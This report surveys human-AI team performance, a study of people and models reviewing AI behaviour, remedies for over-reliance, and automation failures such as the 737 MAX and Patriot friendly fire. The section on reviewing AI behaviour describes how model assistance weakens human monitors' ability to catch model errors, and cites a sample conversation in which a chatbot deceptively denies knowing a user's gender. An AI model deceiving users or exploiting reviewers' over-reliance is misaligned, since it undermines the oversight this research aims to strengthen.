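AI advice usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. Together they did worse than the stronger party on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and better on creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

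The strongest pattern is that combining people with an AI helps more when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. One group of researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. If the errors had been independent, someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. So there was probably room to beat the better of the two in both tasks, but the combination did so only on the birds.

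Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This judgement mattered because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. Another reason may be that equally careful checking does less good when the machine makes fewer errors. The comparison with the higher scorer is also slightly harsh, because chance partly determines which party scores higher in an experiment. That matters most when the two are close, and probably explains little of the loss where the AI was far ahead.

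The results varied widely around the average, which may have depended on the years the studies came from. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open the possibility that newer systems would work better with people.

An update by the same team does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and almost none of the studies overlapped with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (average g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (average g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. For the rest, researchers could tell whether AI had helped people but not whether people had helped the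 AI.

AI agents did the update, from searching for papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on a different family of models check more. They acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this with exam questions. The update's results closely match the 2024 results, which people compiled, and this is somewhat reassuring.

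### People and models reviewing AI behaviour

Reviewers of AI systems have to decide, for example, whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a chatbot's message is deceptive. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested how well people and models do this separately and together. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, including questions of fact, plans for household robots and conversations in which an AI might be lying. They chose datasets hard for current models, since a nearly perfect model leaves almost nothing to correct.

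The study used 416 raters from an online recruitment platform. Each item was answered by three people without help, three with one kind of assistance and three with another, for 35,613 judgements in all. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer. This vote can make people look more accurate than they would be in a workplace with one reviewer. On the cultural questions in the test set, unaided individuals were right 60.2% of the time, and unaided groups of three were right 71.0% of the time.

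Without assistance, people were right on 62.5% of the items and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They failed on different items, so someone who always chose the better of their two answers would have reached 78.0%. For example, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports about insider trading that people judged correctly, while the reverse happened on only two. People also refused 48 unsafe robot tasks that Sonnet would have accepted. Pairing either of the study's two main models with people offered more room for improvement than pairing the models with each other.

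One kind of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The raters did not see how confident Sonnet was. In the other kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater could edit Gemini's answers, and also answered the remaining subtasks and reviewed the result. The whole-number percentages in the table are calculated from the published figures.

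| Assistance, and model used for comparison | People's accuracy | On the model's errors | Where the model was right | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers, Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% | 72% |
| None, Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% | 76.6% |
| Subtasks, Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% | 71% |

Assistance hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but it made their errors much more like the model's. With either kind of assistance, their accuracy on the items that the model got wrong fell from about 36% to about 21%. The subtask assistance looks slightly useful if the person's answer is final, since people who had it scored 64.5%, better than both unaided people and Gemini alone, at about 63%. But they also caught about 40% fewer of the model's errors, which matters if the person is there to catch them.

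In the safety-related items, people's accuracy on detailed plans that a household robot should refuse fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. However, they became better at approving safe plans.

#### How the assistance misled people

Offering alternatives did not make people consider them. On the deception items, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed its user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised the denial as deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it truthful, even though the correct answer was on the list.

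On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Sometimes the partial answers misled raters even when Gemini's conclusion was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface showed only its answers to smaller questions. The three raters each relied on a different one of these answers, and each named a different wrong director.

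#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues ran the assistance conditions they compared as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the raters may have differed between conditions. For the robot plans, 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings and 43 supplied the ratings made with subtasks.

Even so, weaker or less careful raters would probably do worse on all kinds of item. The assisted raters did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they relied on it. The size of the effect is less certain because Shi and colleagues compared people with answers that the models gave separately, which were not always the ones that raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when giving those separate answers but not when assisting people.

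Two faults in the data initially distorted the comparison. On the factual questions, some older ratings had ended up in the unaided condition, so it had about seven votes per item, compared with three in the assisted conditions. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was. On the cultural questions, the software that read the answers discarded 25.8% of the unaided ones because people had typed them in unexpected formats, but it discarded almost none of the answers given with subtasks, which made the subtasks look better than they were. Shi and colleagues corrected both faults, but other testers could easily make the same mistakes.

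#### Choosing between the answers afterwards

Shi and colleagues also tried routing, in which a rule picks either the person's answer or the model's for each item, usually by comparing their confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing. Even when they used the rule that worked best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

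Some rules did help a little. Across all test items, choosing the side whose repeated answers agreed more with each other raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. Choosing the correct side whenever at least one was right would have raised it to 79.1%.

Confidence predicted correctness too weakly for the rule to do better. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among human raters was a weaker guide, at 64%. Confident errors were the worst for safety. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer.

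### Remedies for over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance can easily make people sceptical of good advice as well as bad. When the machine is usually right, a small rise in the wrongful override rate can outweigh a much larger rise in the correction rate. A remedy that makes the combined system worse could therefore look like an improvement in a trial that reports only how many wrong suggestions people rejected.

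One proposal is to show people the machine's evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues (2026) found that raters in a fact-checking task relied on the model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its conclusion. Evidence gives people something to check, instead of only a verdict to accept or reject. But the machine still selects the evidence, and for a blurred photograph there may be nothing to show except the picture. The material shown can also include the verdict. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, raters had to compare two replies to a user, and one of the subtasks Gemini had already answered was which reply was better overall. All three raters agreed with Gemini's answer and got the item wrong.

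Another proposal is to have people make their own judgement before they see the advice. Shi and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on "cognitive forcing", which means designing the task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Telling people to judge first does not seem to be enough. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the program's marks, but the readers still found few of the cancers that the program had not marked. Making people record an answer first may help, because they then have to complete their own search.

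People can become attached to an answer they have recorded. In clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors answered before seeing the machine's advice and often kept wrong answers when the advice was correct. Answering first therefore seems better suited to machines that are no more accurate than their users. With a much more accurate machine, it could preserve more human errors than the number of machine errors it stops people from adopting.

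Warnings are easier to add, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments on telling people that the software can fail. The message had no effect in the first experiment. A stronger message reduced over-reliance in the second, and the third had a similar result with rarer targets. But a general warning does not indicate which cases a reader should doubt, and its effect may fade after a few hundred correct suggestions.

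Many designers have tried adding explanations or confidence levels to the advice. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together. Their 2026 update, however, linked explanations with larger gains over people alone. Both results are compatible with the evidence, cited by Amin and colleagues, that explanations do not reduce over-reliance and may increase it. If an explanation makes people accept more advice, both good and bad, and most of the advice is good, they will do better than they would unaided, even though they are no better at spotting the machine's errors.

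A different approach is to give the person and the machine separate parts of the task, so that neither has to second-guess the other. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work did better than other combinations, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the person or machine was better alone. Other features of those experiments may explain the link, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments of this kind. It also matters who divides the work. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues in which a model's subtasks helped people with questions of fact and reading comprehension but failed completely on detecting deception. The deception subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

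## Supervising and taking over from automated vehicles, aircraft and weapons

A driver or pilot who supervises an automated system may have only a few seconds to decide what to do, and the situation gets worse while they think, whereas a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the scan for another minute. Because a correct decision fails if it comes too late, a tester has to measure how long people take as well as what they choose.

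Some of the best-documented cases come from airliners and air-defence missiles. Their software was older and simpler than today's AI, but their operators had the same task of watching a machine that nearly always worked and stepping in when it failed.

### Notice, understand, decide, act

To stop a failure, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. The intervention works only if:

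time to notice + understand + decide + act < time available

Suppose an automated car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) does not react to a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 56 metres, so the driver must start braking within 3.1 seconds. A driver who needs 1 second to notice the problem, 1 second to understand it, 0.3 seconds to decide and 0.5 seconds to reach the brake will start braking after 2.8 seconds and stop about 10 metres short of the lorry. If noticing and understanding each take half a second longer, the car will hit the lorry at about 65 km/h.

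These figures are invented, but they show why an average is a poor summary of a takeover test. A group of drivers who average 2.8 seconds may include many who need more than 3.1. Testers should report how many people were too slow for the situation and time each step separately to find where the delay arose.

| Step | What can lengthen it | What a tester can record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Long, uneventful supervision, or a machine that hides a growing fault | Time from the start of the fault until the person looks at the relevant cue |
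| Understand | No recent picture of the situation, an unclear mode, or several alarms at once | Time until the person identifies the fault correctly |
| Decide | Competing procedures, or doubt about who has authority | Time until the person commits to an action, and which action |
| Act | Lost manual skill, or controls that are hard to reach or move | Time to the first action, and time until the system is safe |

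Long periods of supervision affect people's actions as well as their attention. The engineering psychologist John Hawley spent decades working on the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) cites considerable evidence that people who have been out of direct control are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to take the right action afterwards. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

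### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the supervisor's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers may automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but still leave the operator the parts they cannot work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets the rare, difficult cases and loses the routine ones that provided practice.

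Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner, and will also find it harder to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. People also find knowledge harder to recall when they seldom use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

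Even a skilled person needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. According to Bainbridge, some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Automatic control can also mask the early signs of a fault. If a leak lowers the pressure in a tank and the controller keeps opening a valve to compensate, the pressure gauge will look normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

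In her paper, she argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. She also does not show that automation makes the whole system less safe. Suppose an unaided operator meets 1,000 hazards and fails on 10 of them, including 4 of the 20 hardest. A machine then handles the other 980 perfectly and leaves those 20 to the operator, who is now out of practice and fails on 6. The operator's failure rate has risen from 1% to 30%, but total failures have fallen from 10 to 6. Of the 29-percentage-point rise, 19 points come from facing only hard cases, since the practised operator already failed on 20% of them, and 10 come from lost skill. To separate the two effects, a tester has to give the same hard cases to operators with and without recent practice.

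Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, manual shutdown is possible. With less time, the operator can rely on responses that need little thought, but these require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process.

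Simulator practice can cover only faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Takeover tests have the same limit: they can measure how quickly people handle the failures that testers have imagined, but they are less informative about other failures.

### The 737 MAX and the missing alarms

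Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX shows the risk of testing a failure without its side effects. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares the pilots' actions with what Boeing had assumed.

The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. To end the cycle, the crew had to turn off the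 electric motor that moved the horizontal tail surface (the stabiliser) and adjust the stabiliser by hand.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement in a flight simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, because Boeing wanted to assess how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

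In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert. Each warning suggested a possible problem, and the crew had to work out which procedure to follow first while holding the nose up.

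Boeing had not tested its assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counteract it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Because of this assumption, it classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training.

#### Three crews with the same fault

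The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor error. They countered several automatic movements before noticing the pattern. The captain turned off the stabiliser motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and turned it off again. The crew completed the flight using manual trim.

The crew on the next flight did not turn the motor off. They extended the flaps for nearly two minutes and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, which made sense for each one but did not remove the cause, and they did not fully counter the last few.

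In Ethiopia, the captain began to counter the first movement about three seconds after it ended but reversed only part of it, and the aircraft was still out of trim after the second one. A test that measured only the time to the first action would have recorded a quick response and missed the incomplete correction. The flight data suggest that after the second movement the crew turned the motor off, as the procedure required, but still had to pull on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor appears to have been on again, and MCAS made one more movement and the nose dropped.

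These flights are too few to estimate a correction rate. They are also a biased sample, because investigators might never have examined the successful flight if the next one had not crashed. But they show that trained crews can respond very differently to the same fault. Assuming a single standard reaction time in a safety assessment would have hidden that variation.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The second aircraft crashed four months later. Written instructions can help a crew decide what to do, but the crew may still not recognise the fault in time or be able to regain control.

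#### Who has to check the assumption

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. One FAA guide allowed assessors to assume that pilots would reduce abnormal control forces immediately, so assessors did not have to consider those forces lasting for long. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method was available to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB's chairman, summarised the later findings by saying that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed.

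The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could produce, and the FAA to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots. It also recommended displays that show a crew which action is most urgent. The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed sensors. Research that the NTSB cites suggests that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. With more warnings, people may therefore notice a fault sooner but take longer to understand it.

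A better simulator test would start with the faulty sensor and let all its effects develop. Testers could run this version and Boeing's simpler one with similar crews to measure how much delay the extra alarms cause. The crews should not know which fault to expect, because a pilot waiting for a stabiliser problem has already done part of the diagnosis.

### Patriot and the unverified human safeguard

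The 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado jet was one of two cases in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In the other, a missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and in the second case it reported a ballistic missile where the F/A-18 was flying. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of their engagements.

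That percentage is alarming, but it depends on the denominator. Over the 41,000 coalition sorties, Patriot shot down roughly one coalition aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The percentage describes how much a crew could trust a decision to fire, while the rate per sortie describes the average danger to a pilot on each flight. An operational test with a few hundred friendly flights would probably have missed such a rare error.

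Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and other targets. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information did not reach operator training or tactics. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested this assumption.

The crews were poorly prepared to do so. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its users were encouraged to react quickly and trust the system. An Army inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. Officials at an Army briefing said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track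 of all aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, although the choice of training was a cause as well as the automation.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide. Without their communications equipment, they had little information to check Patriot's classification against. A person who sees only the machine's output cannot check it very independently, however attentive they are.

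#### The order that fired a missile

Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is slow or unsure, the target therefore escapes in semi-automatic mode, while the missile launches in automatic mode.

After the Tornado incident, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could double-check before it fired. According to Hawley's 2017 account, interference between radars then created a false missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

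Brookings, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, gives a different account, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved without independently checking the information. If the director misunderstood the mode, testers should measure whether people can predict what will happen after each command. If the operator instead accepted a bad recommendation, testers should measure how well people check recommendations. Hawley's account is more specific, and he led the Army's later study of the human factors. But the official inquiry reports are classified, so the public record doesn't establish which account is right.

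#### What the later tests found

In 2006, the Army tested new software intended to correct many of the faults. Hawley's team observed that the test crews finished training without reaching the required level of performance. In the test exercise, crews again shot down friendly aircraft, and many of the earlier human problems reappeared. The Army's evaluators concluded that the current training standard did not adequately prepare operators to use the software.

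Hawley blames part of the problem on how the Army organised its tests. It treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, not as part of the system's performance. Testers relied heavily on questionnaires, although operators who are new to a system may not know what they don't understand. In 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, again found that Patriot's complexity exceeded the operators' capabilities and training.

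Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board had recommended training with confusing scenarios and unannounced surprises. Tests should include these too, because a crew that knows the script can pass without having to recognise a machine error.

According to Brookings, the Army now requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule depends on Patriot classifying the target correctly, and in 2003 Patriot classified both aircraft as missiles. The rule alone would not necessarily have saved either aircraft, so other checks, such as the additional oversight the Army introduced, remain important.

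Bainbridge's advice to automate responses to very fast failures is also hard to apply to Patriot. A plant can often shut down and a car can brake, but an air-defence battery may have no safe default, because holding fire may let a missile through and firing may kill an allied crew. Testers have to measure how often each error happens before anyone can say which default is better.

### Drivers who have to take over

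In cars, a scale from the engineering body SAE International separates supervision from full automation. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the person is still driving and must watch the road. Level 2 systems are driver assistance, even when their names suggest more automation. At Level 3, the car drives under some conditions and may ask the person to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the person never has to intervene.

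In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. An attentive driver would probably have seen the trailer, so such a driver and the software might make few of the same errors in this kind of case. But this driver was not watching the road, so he could not catch the software's error.

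Experience with a system can make this more likely. Kahn and colleagues describe studies in which drivers who learned to use driver assistance by trying it, without training, began to misuse or misunderstand it after only a few encounters. At least one study found that drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Greater trust can lead drivers to ignore warnings, take more risks and react more slowly in emergencies. Shortly before the 2016 crash, Tesla's then president wrote that he had missed motorway exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

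A takeover test with newcomers on a short drive may therefore overstate how well drivers take over, because they expect something to happen and have not yet become comfortable with the system. Testers should include people who have used the system for weeks and let them drive long enough for their usual habits to return. They should also distinguish takeovers prompted by a warning from those in which the driver has to notice the failure unaided.

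#### One weakness in two million cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and acknowledged that the controls on its automatic steering feature might not be enough to prevent misuse.

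The recall concerned how the cars monitored their drivers and did not correct a particular error in recognising objects. But every car in the fleet had the same weakness, which made lapses in drivers' attention more likely.

Tesla could send a software update to its whole fleet over the internet. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched the feature on, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It came with written notes but no training, and drivers could ignore some of the safety features. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the update. Updating software is faster than retraining two million people, but someone still has to test whether the update changes what drivers do.

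### Comparing crash records

Crash records are difficult to use for comparing human and automated driving on real roads because they usually contain more information about crashes than about journeys that ended safely.

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes involving automated or assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. It matched crashes with similar characteristics, such as the type of road and whether it was wet. The data covered 2016 to 2022 and came mainly from California, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024). Automated vehicles appeared safer in many situations but did worse when turning and at dawn or dusk.

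This pattern is more informative than one overall rate because it identifies conditions a tester can investigate. It would also matter to someone deciding where to use the vehicles, since a car that is safer overall may still be a poor choice for a delivery route that starts before sunrise and has many turns.

Crash counts do not show which kind of vehicle crashes more often. There are far more human-driven cars, so they would have more crashes in total even if each was much safer. Abdel-Aty and Ding call the number of crashes per distance travelled crucial to the comparison. The invented table shows why the distance travelled in each condition is also needed. In it, both kinds of car have the same crash rate in daylight, and both have the same, higher rate at dawn or dusk.

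| For every 100 million miles | Automated cars | Human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in daylight | 60 million | 90 million |
| Miles at dawn or dusk | 40 million | 10 million |
| Daylight crashes, at 1 per million miles | 60 | 90 |
| Dawn or dusk crashes, at 2 per million miles | 80 | 20 |
| All crashes | 140 | 110 |
| Share of crashes at dawn or dusk | 57% | 18% |

The automated cars drive more at dawn and dusk, which makes them appear to crash 27% more often and to have a particular problem in poor light, though neither is true. The mix of roads can also mislead. If automated cars drive mostly on motorways, which have few junctions and pedestrians, an overall comparison with all human driving will make them look safer than they are. Matching crashes by road type does not solve this unless the distance driven on each type is also known.

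#### Assistance mixed with automation

According to heise online's *Study*, the 2,100 crashes also mix those of Level 2 vehicles, which a person supervises, with those of Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under certain conditions. A combined result does not describe either type. If assisted cars crash more often when turning, the machine may have turned badly or the driver may have taken over too late, and only the first problem would matter for a driverless car.

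With driver assistance, crash records also omit the machine errors that drivers correct. Suppose a system has two crashes per million miles because the machine fails and the driver does not step in. The machine could be making four dangerous errors per million miles, of which drivers correct half, or 200, of which they correct 99%. Without a driver, it might crash about four times per million miles in the first case and about 200 times in the second. A good record with a human supervisor is therefore weak evidence that the car can drive alone. Testers need to count the driver's interventions and judge what would have happened without them.

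A driverless car's record also does not show how well an assisted driver would do with the same software, because the driver might interrupt correct manoeuvres or fail to pay attention.

#### Missing reports and the choice of human benchmark

Uneven reporting can reverse a comparison of crash rates. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles, most of them minor, and report four. An automated fleet has six and reports every one, perhaps because its sensors record each contact. The official figures would show 50% more crashes for the automated fleet, although it had 40% fewer. Comparing only severe crashes reduces this problem because people are more likely to report them. But severe crashes are rarer, so the comparison is less precise, and it leaves out minor crashes.

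The fair human benchmark for an automated vehicle depends on the decision being made. A city that wants to know whether driverless taxis would reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including some who are tired or drunk, on the same streets and at the same times. A regulator asking whether a machine drives as well as a careful person needs a stricter benchmark, such as sober and attentive drivers. If the automated cars are newer than the human-driven ones, better brakes and crash protection may account for part of any difference in injuries.

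Driver assistance is best evaluated by comparing people who have the feature with similar people who drive the same model without it on similar roads. Comparing miles driven with the feature on and off in one car is less reliable, because drivers may use it mainly on easy roads and take over when conditions become difficult. A crash a few seconds after the driver takes over should still count against the combined system. Otherwise, the crash would be attributed to the driver even though the machine created the situation, and handing over too late would improve the machine's results.

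## Experiments that test people and machines together

Crash records are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to use assistance. In an experiment, the tester decides who works with the machine and on which cases, so if people do better with it, easier roads or more careful drivers are less likely to be the reason. Experiments are somewhat less realistic, however, because people know they are being watched and often know that nobody depends on their answers.

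### Person alone, machine alone and both together

In the basic experiment, people judge a set of cases alone, the machine processes the same cases alone, and people judge them with the machine's output in view. The tester marks all three sets of results against one answer key, then separates the cases the machine got wrong from those it got right. The aided results give the correction rate on the first group and the wrongful override rate on the second.

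The unaided results should be split the same way, because cases that a machine gets wrong are often harder for people too. Suppose analysts who see a classifier's labels are right on 50% of the photographs it mislabels and 95% of the rest, while other analysts who don't see the labels are right on 60% and 88%. Wrong labels then lower accuracy by 10 points, not by the 45 points between the aided analysts' two scores, and correct labels raise it by 7.

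| Comparison | Question it answers | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone and machine alone | Which is more accurate, and do they fail on the same cases? | Not needed if both judge the same cases |
| Both together and person alone | Does the machine help people? | Needed, either to decide who gets the machine or to decide the order in which each person works with and without it |
| Both together and machine alone | Does the person add anything? | Not needed, but the people must resemble the real users |
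| Correct output and wrong output | How much does a wrong output mislead people? | Needed to separate the effect of the output from the difficulty of the case |

For the last comparison, the tester can show a photograph with a correct label to a random half of the analysts and with a wrong label to the rest. The photograph is equally hard for both groups, so any difference beyond chance comes from the label. But the tester has to invent at least one of the labels, and an invented error may be easier to spot than a real one.

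### Order, practice and training

Each person can work both with and without the machine, which removes differences in skill between the two conditions. But practice, fatigue and memory can then affect the results. If everybody works alone in the morning and with the machine in the afternoon, the tester can't separate the machine's effect from that of the morning's practice.

A cross-over design reduces this problem. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists, one senior and one junior, looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on scans of 100 patients. In the first session, they read the scans of a randomly chosen group of patients with AI assistance and the rest without it. In the second, the groups were swapped. Because both conditions appeared in both sessions, a general improvement with practice would help them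 about equally.

The readers could still remember a patient, or a mark the AI had placed on the scan. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that studies often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case and show images and tests in random order. But a month does not undo general learning. A radiologist who has seen the AI mark aneurysms at a particular fork in an artery may look there from then on, even without the AI. The unaided results would then improve, and the AI would appear to help less than it does.

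The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends that doctors in a study read the scans and see the marks in the same order as they will in practice. If the marks will be available throughout the reading, the study should have separate sessions with and without them. If doctors are supposed to look at the marks only after their own reading, the study can record their answers before and after seeing the marks in one session.

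That one-session design is cheap to run and lets testers see directly which answers people change. But the aided answer always comes second, so it also benefits from a second look at the image. To measure that benefit, a tester could ask some randomly chosen readers to look again without any marks. The design also requires people to record their own answer first, which some would not do in ordinary work.

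Training needs to match ordinary use too. In the aneurysm study, each radiologist practised on two cases, which may be enough to learn the interface but is too few to learn where the AI fails. As in takeover tests, the tester can recruit people who already use the system or give newcomers long practice with feedback. Reporting the correction rate separately for early and late cases also shows whether people are still learning, becoming tired or starting to trust the machine too much.

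### Studies with many readers and many cases

A radiology department wants to know whether an aid will help its own radiologists with next year's patients, but few of these people will have taken part in the study. The study's readers and cases are therefore both samples. Ten excellent readers might gain nothing from an aid that would help average ones, and an aid might do well on 50 scans that happen to suit it. The usual design for testing imaging aids is the multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several readers judge many cases with and without the aid.

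Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe a statistical model that separates these sources of uncertainty. When every reader judges every case under both conditions, it can be written in this simplified form, with n readers and m cases:

variance of the measured gain = A/n + B/m + D/(nm)

A reflects how much the gain varies between readers, B reflects how much it varies between cases, and D covers all other variation, such as one reader's lapse on one scan. Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but not A/n, and adding readers does not shrink B/m. A tester with three readers and thousands of scans will therefore know little about the gain for other readers.

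Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with an earlier study in which five radiologists used two kinds of MRI scan to look for tears in the wall of the aorta. Their measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased patient as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table shows how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 in AUC.

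| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

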